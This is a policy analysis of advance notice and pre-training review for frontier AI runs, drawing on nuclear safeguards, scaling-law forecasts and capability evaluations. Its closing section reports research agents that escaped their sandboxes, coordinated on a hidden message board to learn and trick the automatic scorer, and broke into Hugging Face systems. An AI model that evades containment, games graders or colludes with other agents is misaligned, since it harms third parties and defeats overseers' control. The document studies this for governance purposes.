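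After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's governing board changed the rule in 1992. The new version, Modified Code 3.1, requires a country to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. Each country had to accept the change because the rule is part of the detailed arrangements it agrees with the agency.

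Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003. In March 2007 it told the agency that it was returning to the 1976 version, and the agency replied that a country could not make that change alone. In September 2009, Iran disclosed that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. The disclosure was years late under the modified rule but still in time under the 1976 version, because the plant contained no nuclear material.

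Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after withdrawing from the modified rule. The agency had information that design work had begun in 2006, and satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The agency concluded that Iran had broken its obligations. Iran applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, and the agency still maintains that the rule binds Iran.

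Training runs could raise the same problems. When a rule depends on a decision, people can dispute when the decision happened. Under the EU's rule, for example, a developer could say that its plans are still unsettled. A notice law would therefore work better if a specific document or act triggered the notice, such as the approval of a run's budget or the reservation of its chips. The agency could challenge Iran's dates because it had evidence from outside the country. Without such evidence, a recipient would have to accept whatever date the developer gave.

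The comparison is weaker where it depends on the physical plant. Nuclear inspectors also face equipment with two uses, since Shavit notes that the same centrifuges can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But an enrichment plant takes years to build and does one kind of work, while a developer can move chips from serving customers to a training run in far less time than it takes to build a new facility. Design information for a data centre would show how large a run the company could do there, much as the cluster reports in the American draft rule would have done, but not when it would start one.

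Inspectors can also measure uranium after the fact, because it stays in containers and tiny particles on a wall can reveal what a plant has produced. Computation leaves nothing comparable unless someone records it at the time, so an inspector who arrives six months later depends on the records that survive. The IAEA also has treaty rights to inspect, while METR and the evaluators at OpenAI work under agreements the companies accepted voluntarily.

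A closer equivalent to modified Code 3.1 would require a developer to file two notices, one when it committed to a large site and another when it assigned chips to a particular run. The recipient could confirm the first through suppliers, power companies and satellite images. To confirm the second, it would need booking records or someone inside the company.

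## How well a model's abilities can be forecast before training

A recipient who has confirmed every number in a compute plan still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Forecasters usually do this in two steps. They first predict the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. They then use the loss to estimate the model's downstream capabilities, meaning how well it will do on real tasks. Developers can predict loss accurately if they train the new model in much the same way as their small test models. Predictions of capabilities are much less reliable, especially for the dangerous ones that a government would most want to know about. Post-training can also add capabilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

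### From the size of a run to its loss

To calculate a model's loss, researchers give it some text and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 1% adds 4.61. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 1.94 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7.

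The best-known formula for predicting loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the formula for computation. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

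1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from the paper's graphs and found that these constants fitted it poorly. Their *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) gives rounded values of E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the unrounded values, the prediction for Chinchilla is 1.97, only slightly higher than with the original constants.

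The gap widens for larger models. The invented developer from the earlier examples plans to train a trillion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens. The original constants predict a loss of 1.78 and the corrected ones 1.87. That 0.09 difference is large relative to the predicted improvement over Chinchilla, which is 0.15 with the original constants and only 0.10 with the corrected ones. Both sets of constants come from essentially the same experiments, so a good part of the forecast depends on how someone fits the curve.

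Under either version, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. If a developer divides its computation well between parameters and data, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the original constants, the exponent is about −0.15, so ten times as much computation reduces that part by about 30%. If a model's loss is 0.25 above E, the first tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.075 and the second by about 0.05.

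OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers trained small models in the same way as the large one, using up to 10,000 times less computation, then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the full run. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The team made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any results from it, so the forecast came only slightly too late for an advance notice. But no outsider could have made it, because OpenAI did not publish the small runs or even GPT-4's size.

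### When the recipe changes

The constants in such a formula describe a particular combination of data, architecture, training method and way of dividing text into tokens. A developer that changes any of these may need new constants.

Tokens are the simplest example. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94 per token and its tokens average four characters, or 0.485 per character. A model that predicts the text equally well but whose tokens average five characters would have a loss of about 2.43 per token, which would look much worse. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character or per byte.

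A better training method is harder to correct for. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the computation, the part of the loss above E will be about 15% lower than the old formula predicts. The developer can measure the improvement with new small experiments, but a government that has only the old constants would underestimate the model.

Small experiments can also mislead. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of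 the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

This helps developers, who can afford to tune small models thoroughly. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors, and their test model was only eight times larger than the largest one they used for fitting. The invented developer's model would be more than 3,700 times larger than their test model. Besides the expected loss, a recipient should therefore ask how large the developer's biggest test run was and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

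### The jump in 2026

OpenAI has since published a much longer record. In November 2026, its chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 pretrained OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's code. Pachocki proposes loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the loss record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

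Extending the old trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of less than 0.02, but on the new trend loss fell by about 0.12. A standard scaling law would not have predicted the larger fall either, since it implies diminishing returns from steady growth in computation. So either OpenAI's computation for pretraining grew much faster than before, or its recipe improved, or both. The published chart doesn't show which, because it gives dates instead of training computation, so Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

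In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the jump. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity within a few months. The comment cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the timing. If it is right, people inside the company could have seen the jump coming, while outsiders who looked only at past models could not. A notice in late 2025 that gave the size of the planned run and mentioned a new recipe would have been valuable to a government, even without a precise forecast.

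Some of the jump could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A change in 2024 could not easily explain a break in 2026. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

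### From loss to what a model can do

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but researchers disagree about whether abilities improve smoothly too. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size, beyond which scores rose sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, the rise began at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute for GPT-3 and 10^23 for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them.

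Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it will score p^10. As p rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. A test that gave partial credit would show steady progress.

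The reply explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them much easier to forecast. Predicting whether a model will finish a task requires predicting the all-or-nothing score, and small errors in p produce large errors in that score. Still, the reply gives forecasters a quantity they can measure in small models long before those models can complete the task.

OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. It recorded the forecast before training finished and used only information from before the run. The forecast was accurate for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method worked only for problems that the small models sometimes solved. On a different test, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed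 the trend.

For Llama 3 405B, Meta first used small runs to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on a multiple-choice science test, then used that to estimate how many questions it would get right. The extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude in computation and was only slightly too low. Meta describes this as part of planning the run, but it doesn't seem to have published the forecast beforehand. The result also covers only one benchmark, in a familiar format.

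Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such forecasts could work. For 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, they looked at how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth improvement that a simple formula could capture. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

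They also found that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between sets of training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one set looked better when they used web text and another when they used computer code. They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and showed three on which the groups' trends differed. One task had a clean trend in one group's results and an irregular one in the other's, although the groups had trained on some of the same data.

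All of these results come from models that already existed, so the paper measures how well a formula fits known results. Forecasting in advance would normally be harder. But many of the models were too small to do much on difficult tasks, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might solve some of the problems, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that 61% of a frontier model's abilities are unpredictable. Given that figure, a developer should still show that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

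Averages are easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average error of two larger models across a set of tasks, using experiments that took a twentieth of the computation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained at several sizes and with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five language tasks against loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. The models were too small to score much above chance on tests of mathematics, trivia and programming, so for those the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers, and again all the runs fell on one curve.

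The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 finding. An average over five tasks can improve smoothly even when performance on individual tasks doesn't. The training data may also matter. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size or architecture differs. Developers keep improving their data, so a planned frontier model will rarely be trained on the same data as earlier models. The average is also often the wrong quantity for a government to forecast, since a single dangerous skill could rise sharply while the average changes only a little.

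OpenAI's models show how far loss and ability can diverge when training recipes change. Mowshowitz points out that their loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. According to Techkoll, loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but neither of two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, showed a matching change in trend. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly moves. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both periods.

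### Forecasting from other models' scores

An outsider usually has no small training runs to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most earlier methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or meaningful benchmark scores from many models. Someone assessing a single new run may have neither. Governments can, however, study models that others have already released.

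Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied roughly 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, though some families gained more ability than others from the same computation. In one test, they used curves fitted to models trained with less than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to predict how larger models would do on tasks that Wei and colleagues might have called emergent. They also used standard benchmark scores to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

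These predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 and the other models in the main tests already existed. The researchers made the predictions without using the stronger models' results on the task. Their forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent also used its scores on simpler tests, which are not available before a model is trained. A developer could estimate those scores from the planned amount of computation and its own earlier models, but this would add another source of error and would not work well for a company with a new training method or no earlier models.

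In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn made forecasts before the results were known. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, using earlier results to predict later ones. The method they chose predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They warned that this might be too low because the forecast ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

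The forecast turned out about six points too high. Leading scores at the end of 2025 were around 81%, the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. That is a respectable error for a forecast made about a year ahead, particularly as flawed questions may have made a perfect score impossible. But the forecast was for the best agent in the world on a certain date, so an official could not have used it to tell whether a particular run starting in March would produce that agent, an ordinary model, or something much better.

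Forecasts based on dates also fail when the trend changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Someone who extended the old trend for two years would have predicted only a little over half of the actual gain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Progress also sped up on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but later (from October 2024) and by less (40%).

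### How well forecasts capture dangerous abilities

Most forecasting studies use general tests because many models have been scored on them over the years. There are fewer tests for dangerous abilities, and developers often keep the details of those tests private. A forecast of general ability can also miss a specific dangerous skill if the developer has changed its training in a way that happens to improve it.

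The best recent test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

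An official who had relied on the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026 instead of April. The ends of the interval give dates from July 2026 to May 2027. A seven-month error is large for anyone who has to fix vulnerable software before such a model is released. But this comparison was made after the release, so it measures how much the model surprised outsiders, not what Anthropic expected before training.

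Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and even after Mythos Preview's release, Epoch AI could not say how much better the model was at it. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Nobody can check a forecast of an improvement that experts can't measure even after release.

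Testing only an unfinished model can also lead a government to underestimate the finished one. Some early evaluations used a version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the model could not complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. AISI later found that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

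Results from AISI's other simulation, The Last Ones, show why long tasks are hard to forecast. The simulation has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

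Suppose each of the 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would finish 0.96^32, or about 27%, of its attempts. At 98%, it would finish 52%. A forecast that was off by two percentage points on each step would be off by a factor of nearly two on the whole attack. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this calculation is too simple, but small errors can still compound.

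Experts have also misjudged progress in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology and forecasting experts around the start of 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Most expected that AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team within months of the survey. The experts were judging AI in general and had no information about planned runs, so a well-informed notice might have helped. This is only one question, but together with the Mythos Preview case it suggests that officials should not treat the absence of a worrying forecast as evidence that a run is safe.

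### What post-training and tools add

Even a perfect forecast of a model's pretraining loss would not fully predict its abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Techkoll's report on the article, large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable while hardly changing their loss. A notice that covers only pretraining may therefore cover the part of development that developers forecast best but miss much of what makes the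 model powerful.

Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, fitted S-shaped curves to how a model's scores changed with the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. Results from the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) predicted its later scores well. This can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it requires tens of thousands of GPU-hours of results from a run already under way. The method predicts performance on problems similar to those in training, so it can't easily show whether training a model on mathematics will make it better at hacking.

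The same model can also look ordinary or alarming depending on how much computation and which tools it gets. AISI let models generate up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its attack simulations. Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expects it would do better still with more. By contrast, the WeirdML V2 benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on that benchmark, although its three other measures showed one after developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The difference may be because recent training has focused on agents with more freedom.

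A developer may not have chosen those tools when it files a notice, and customers may add their own later. The developer could still state how much reinforcement learning it plans, what kinds of task it will train the model on, and how much computation it will allow per answer in its tests. Two weeks before its run, the hypothetical developer still has only a range for the amount of reinforcement learning. It should give a separate forecast for each end of that range, since a model with three times as much of this training could have quite different skills.

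The table shows how accurate forecasts have been so far. The errors it lists are from particular cases, so a new forecast could be considerably more or less accurate.

| What someone wants to forecast | Information needed | Error in known cases | Can outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss with a familiar recipe | Planned parameters and tokens, and well-tuned small runs | Very small for GPT-4, from runs with up to 10,000 times less computation; two fits to the Chinchilla data differ by 0.09 for a trillion-parameter model | Only if the developer shares its small runs |
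| Pretraining loss with a new recipe | New small runs; past models alone are a poor guide | OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than the earlier trend | Not reliably; the developer can if it has tested the recipe |
| Average score on familiar benchmarks | Loss, and scores from smaller models with similar data | Often small, but mostly in tests on models that already existed | Partly, using public models |
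| Score on one particular task | Evidence that the task improves predictably | Simple formulas fitted only 18 of 46 tasks | Mostly only the developer |
| The best agents in the world on a given date | Public scores and release dates | 87% forecast for a software test, against about 81% | Yes, but the forecast is not about a particular run |
| Skill at exploiting software flaws | Results from recent cybersecurity tests | Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend | Yes, roughly; the developer also knows about changes in training |
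| Gains from post-training and tools | Planned practice tasks, amount of reinforcement learning, tools and computation per answer | No established margin; GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points apart with similar loss | No; the developer can forecast some gains once reinforcement learning has begun |

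## What a reviewer could do before training starts

No law in force in the United States or the EU requires anyone to review a training plan before a large run begins, so pre-training review is still mostly a proposal. Because forecasts of a model's abilities are often wrong, a reviewer would do best to focus on things the developer controls, such as security, monitoring and testing.

### From a plan to a list of actions

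*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* sorts what developers should report into three groups: how they build and use their systems, what risks and harms they have found, and what they do to reduce them. A review before training needs information from each group, but it has to rely on forecasts and lessons from older models because the new model has no test results yet.

The table shows how a review might go if the invented developer sent its plan on 1 December, three months before pretraining.

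| What the developer submits | What the reviewer does with it | What might come out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast abilities, with error ranges | Compares earlier forecasts with results, and plans for the upper end of the range | Questions about the method; a list of skills to test first |
| Protection of the weights | Checks which measures will work on 1 March, and who could copy a checkpoint | A recommendation to finish certain measures before training |
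| Choice of data | Looks for material that could teach dangerous skills, and asks what the developer removes | A recommendation to filter a topic, or to test for it later |
| Monitoring during training | Asks what the monitors cover, who gets the alerts and who can stop the run | An agreed list of events to report |
| Planned test points | Checks that testers, computing and time will be available | A dated test schedule |
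| Limits on internal use | Asks which staff and AI agents may use the unfinished model, and with what tools | A recommendation to test the model before wider use |

Some of these questions need answers before training starts. A developer can remove a set of virology papers from its data in February with fairly little effort, but it can't easily remove what the model has learned from them by May. The weights also exist from the first hours of training. A thief who copied the checkpoint from day 60 of the 87-day run would get a model that had completed more than two thirds of its planned pretraining.

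The reviewer could calculate when the model will reach each test point. On the planned cluster, it would reach 10^26 FLOP around 30 March and 2 × 10^26 around 28 April, and finish pretraining around 27 May. If testers need ten days with each checkpoint and training continues meanwhile, the run will use another 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a tenth of its total, before they report. The reviewer and the developer could agree in advance whether training should continue during the tests and which results would make the developer stop.

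A reviewer could also reasonably ask whether the developer's compute plan sets aside time for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it covers. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, generating attempts takes 57% of the computation, so monitoring all of them would add about 11%. For a stage of 10^26 FLOP, that is a little over three days on the invented cluster.

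Most reviews would probably end with questions and a test schedule. If the reviewer found something serious, such as a site that would not be secure by 1 March, it could refer the case to a body with legal power over the run. The December filing leaves 90 days for this. A filing on 15 February would leave two weeks, less than the 30 days the American draft rule would have given companies to answer a first set of questions.

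### What developers assess for themselves

OpenAI has come closest to requiring this kind of review, though for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed forecasting as one of the company's methods for handling catastrophic risks. The 2025 version requires safeguards during development, but only once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. That rule has no effect until someone tests the unfinished model or makes a good guess about its capability.

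A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The evaluations it describes are done before deployment. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which includes development, but the framework doesn't appear to require any before pretraining. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight.

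After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. In effect, OpenAI was reviewing its own large run before starting it.

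The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those for nuclear plants, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its main safeguard for research was to contain models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

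Other frameworks have relied on tests at intervals. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in post-training. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both schedules can be applied only once there is a model to test. The companies have since revised these policies, and it is less clear what either now requires before pretraining. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining shows that a developer can check its own readiness before it starts, but that was a single decision by Anthropic's management.

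The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is similar. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and to complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. A reviewer could use that estimate before a training run, but the Code doesn't tie the estimate to the start of a run.

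### What experts thought in 2023

Experts supported pre-training assessment well before developers adopted anything like it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 possible practices for leading AI developers. Of these, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI developers, and most of the others at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

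| Practice | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 92.2% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Assess risks before training powerful models | 94.1% | 78.4% | 5.9% | 1.65 |
| Register large upcoming runs with a state body | 78.4% | 37.3% | 9.8% | 1.06 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 |

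Respondents thus favored assessment before training much more than telling a government about the run. Registration had the lowest mean score of all the development practices. Schuett and colleagues guess that people were unsure which state body would receive the information, since the question didn't specify one. Still, registering a run scored slightly higher than notifying a government before deployment, which is closer to what American policy later adopted. Registration's mean score was 0.87 among respondents from AI developers and 1.64 among academics, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

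These figures record opinion in one small field more than three years ago. The researchers chose people they considered leading experts and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. The statements were also abstract. For example, "AGI labs should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models" does not specify who would do the assessment, what it would contain or what would happen if it went badly, and people who agreed with the statement might disagree about all three. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about developers' pre-training assessments.

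### Preparations that don't depend on the forecast

Some decisions require a roughly accurate forecast of what each model will do. A reviewer would need one to pick the two most dangerous plans out of twenty, or to tell hospitals that a certain model will make a certain kind of attack easier. A wrong forecast in these cases could do harm by directing attention to the wrong run.

Other preparations are useful over a wide range of outcomes. Evaluators with security clearances or experience in virology are scarce, and so are secure sites where they can work. A government that knows a model is due in late May can book both in December. The testers are then ready if the model is unusually capable, and if it turns out to be ordinary, the government has lost some staff time.

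Deciding what security a run needs also takes little forecasting, because any frontier model is worth stealing. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that adding protection late is expensive. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work into better isolated environments, and in August many jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI was partly responding to an emergency, so a planned upgrade might cost less. Even so, a developer that learned of the requirement before a run could at least schedule the work.

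Warning defenders falls somewhere in between. The best example of early help to defenders is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic didn't release a model of the same class for general use until 9 June, which gave defenders about two months. The rise in recorded software flaws that spring suggests they used the time.

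Glasswing's partners had a finished model, Mythos Preview, so they could search their own code and repair particular weaknesses. Notice before training would not have let them do this, but it could have warned them months earlier that a model with stronger hacking skills might be coming. They could then have listed their old systems, hired people to fix flaws and decided who would approve urgent repairs. These preparations would have been worthwhile even if Mythos Preview had turned out to be weaker than expected, because attackers exploit old systems anyway. But defenders would soon ignore warnings if they received one for every large run. A reviewer could therefore start by warning only a few organisations with the most to repair, and warn more once a checkpoint had shown real hacking skill.

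### Whether release is too late for a review

The break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that a review tied to release can come too late. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that only a few staff used and that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring testing before release would not have covered it.

The break-in happened during a routine test of the model's hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. On 8 July the agents began to get around this restriction through a shared store of software packages. From 11 to 13 July they used passwords and access keys they had found online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take control of part of Hugging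 Face's infrastructure. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents cooperated. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built inside the package store. About 700 joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

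A notice that only announced the training run would almost certainly not have prevented this. The prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had built for customers, so its size would have looked ordinary. The important differences came from post-training, in which OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. If that stage had started from an existing base model, some notice rules might not have covered it.

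A fuller notice that gave the training objectives might have helped a little. A reviewer who read "persistence" and "multi-agent collaboration" could have asked how OpenAI kept agents apart. A good answer would have revealed that many of them shared a login for the package store. The reviewer could also have asked about the tests. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But these questions are much easier to think of in hindsight, and an official reading a plan in the spring might well have missed them.

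An agreement about reporting during training could have made the most difference, because there were early warning signs. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet, and an internal team had seen both message board activity and forbidden internet access. That was 43 days before the agents in the July test escaped their restrictions. On 27 June staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym test, but decided they did not need to stop it. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to tell an outside reviewer whenever an agent got onto the internet without permission, someone with no stake in the schedule would have heard in May. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more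 than a day before the breach.

The case is therefore a reason not to wait until release to review a model, but it doesn't show that the review has to come before pretraining, because the worrying behaviour developed later. When OpenAI went back over one of the reinforcement learning runs behind the prototype, it found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more frequent as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted this from the training plan, but a reviewer who examined the model halfway through training could have seen it.

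People who prefer to review checkpoints and finished models can argue that testers can measure what a checkpoint does, without having to trust a forecast that could be months out. Reviewing plans would also take some of the testers' limited time away from models. A favourable review before training might do harm if staff later treated it as proof that the model was safe. Some strong advocates of regulation also concentrate on models that exist. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", but their letter didn't ask for a review before training.

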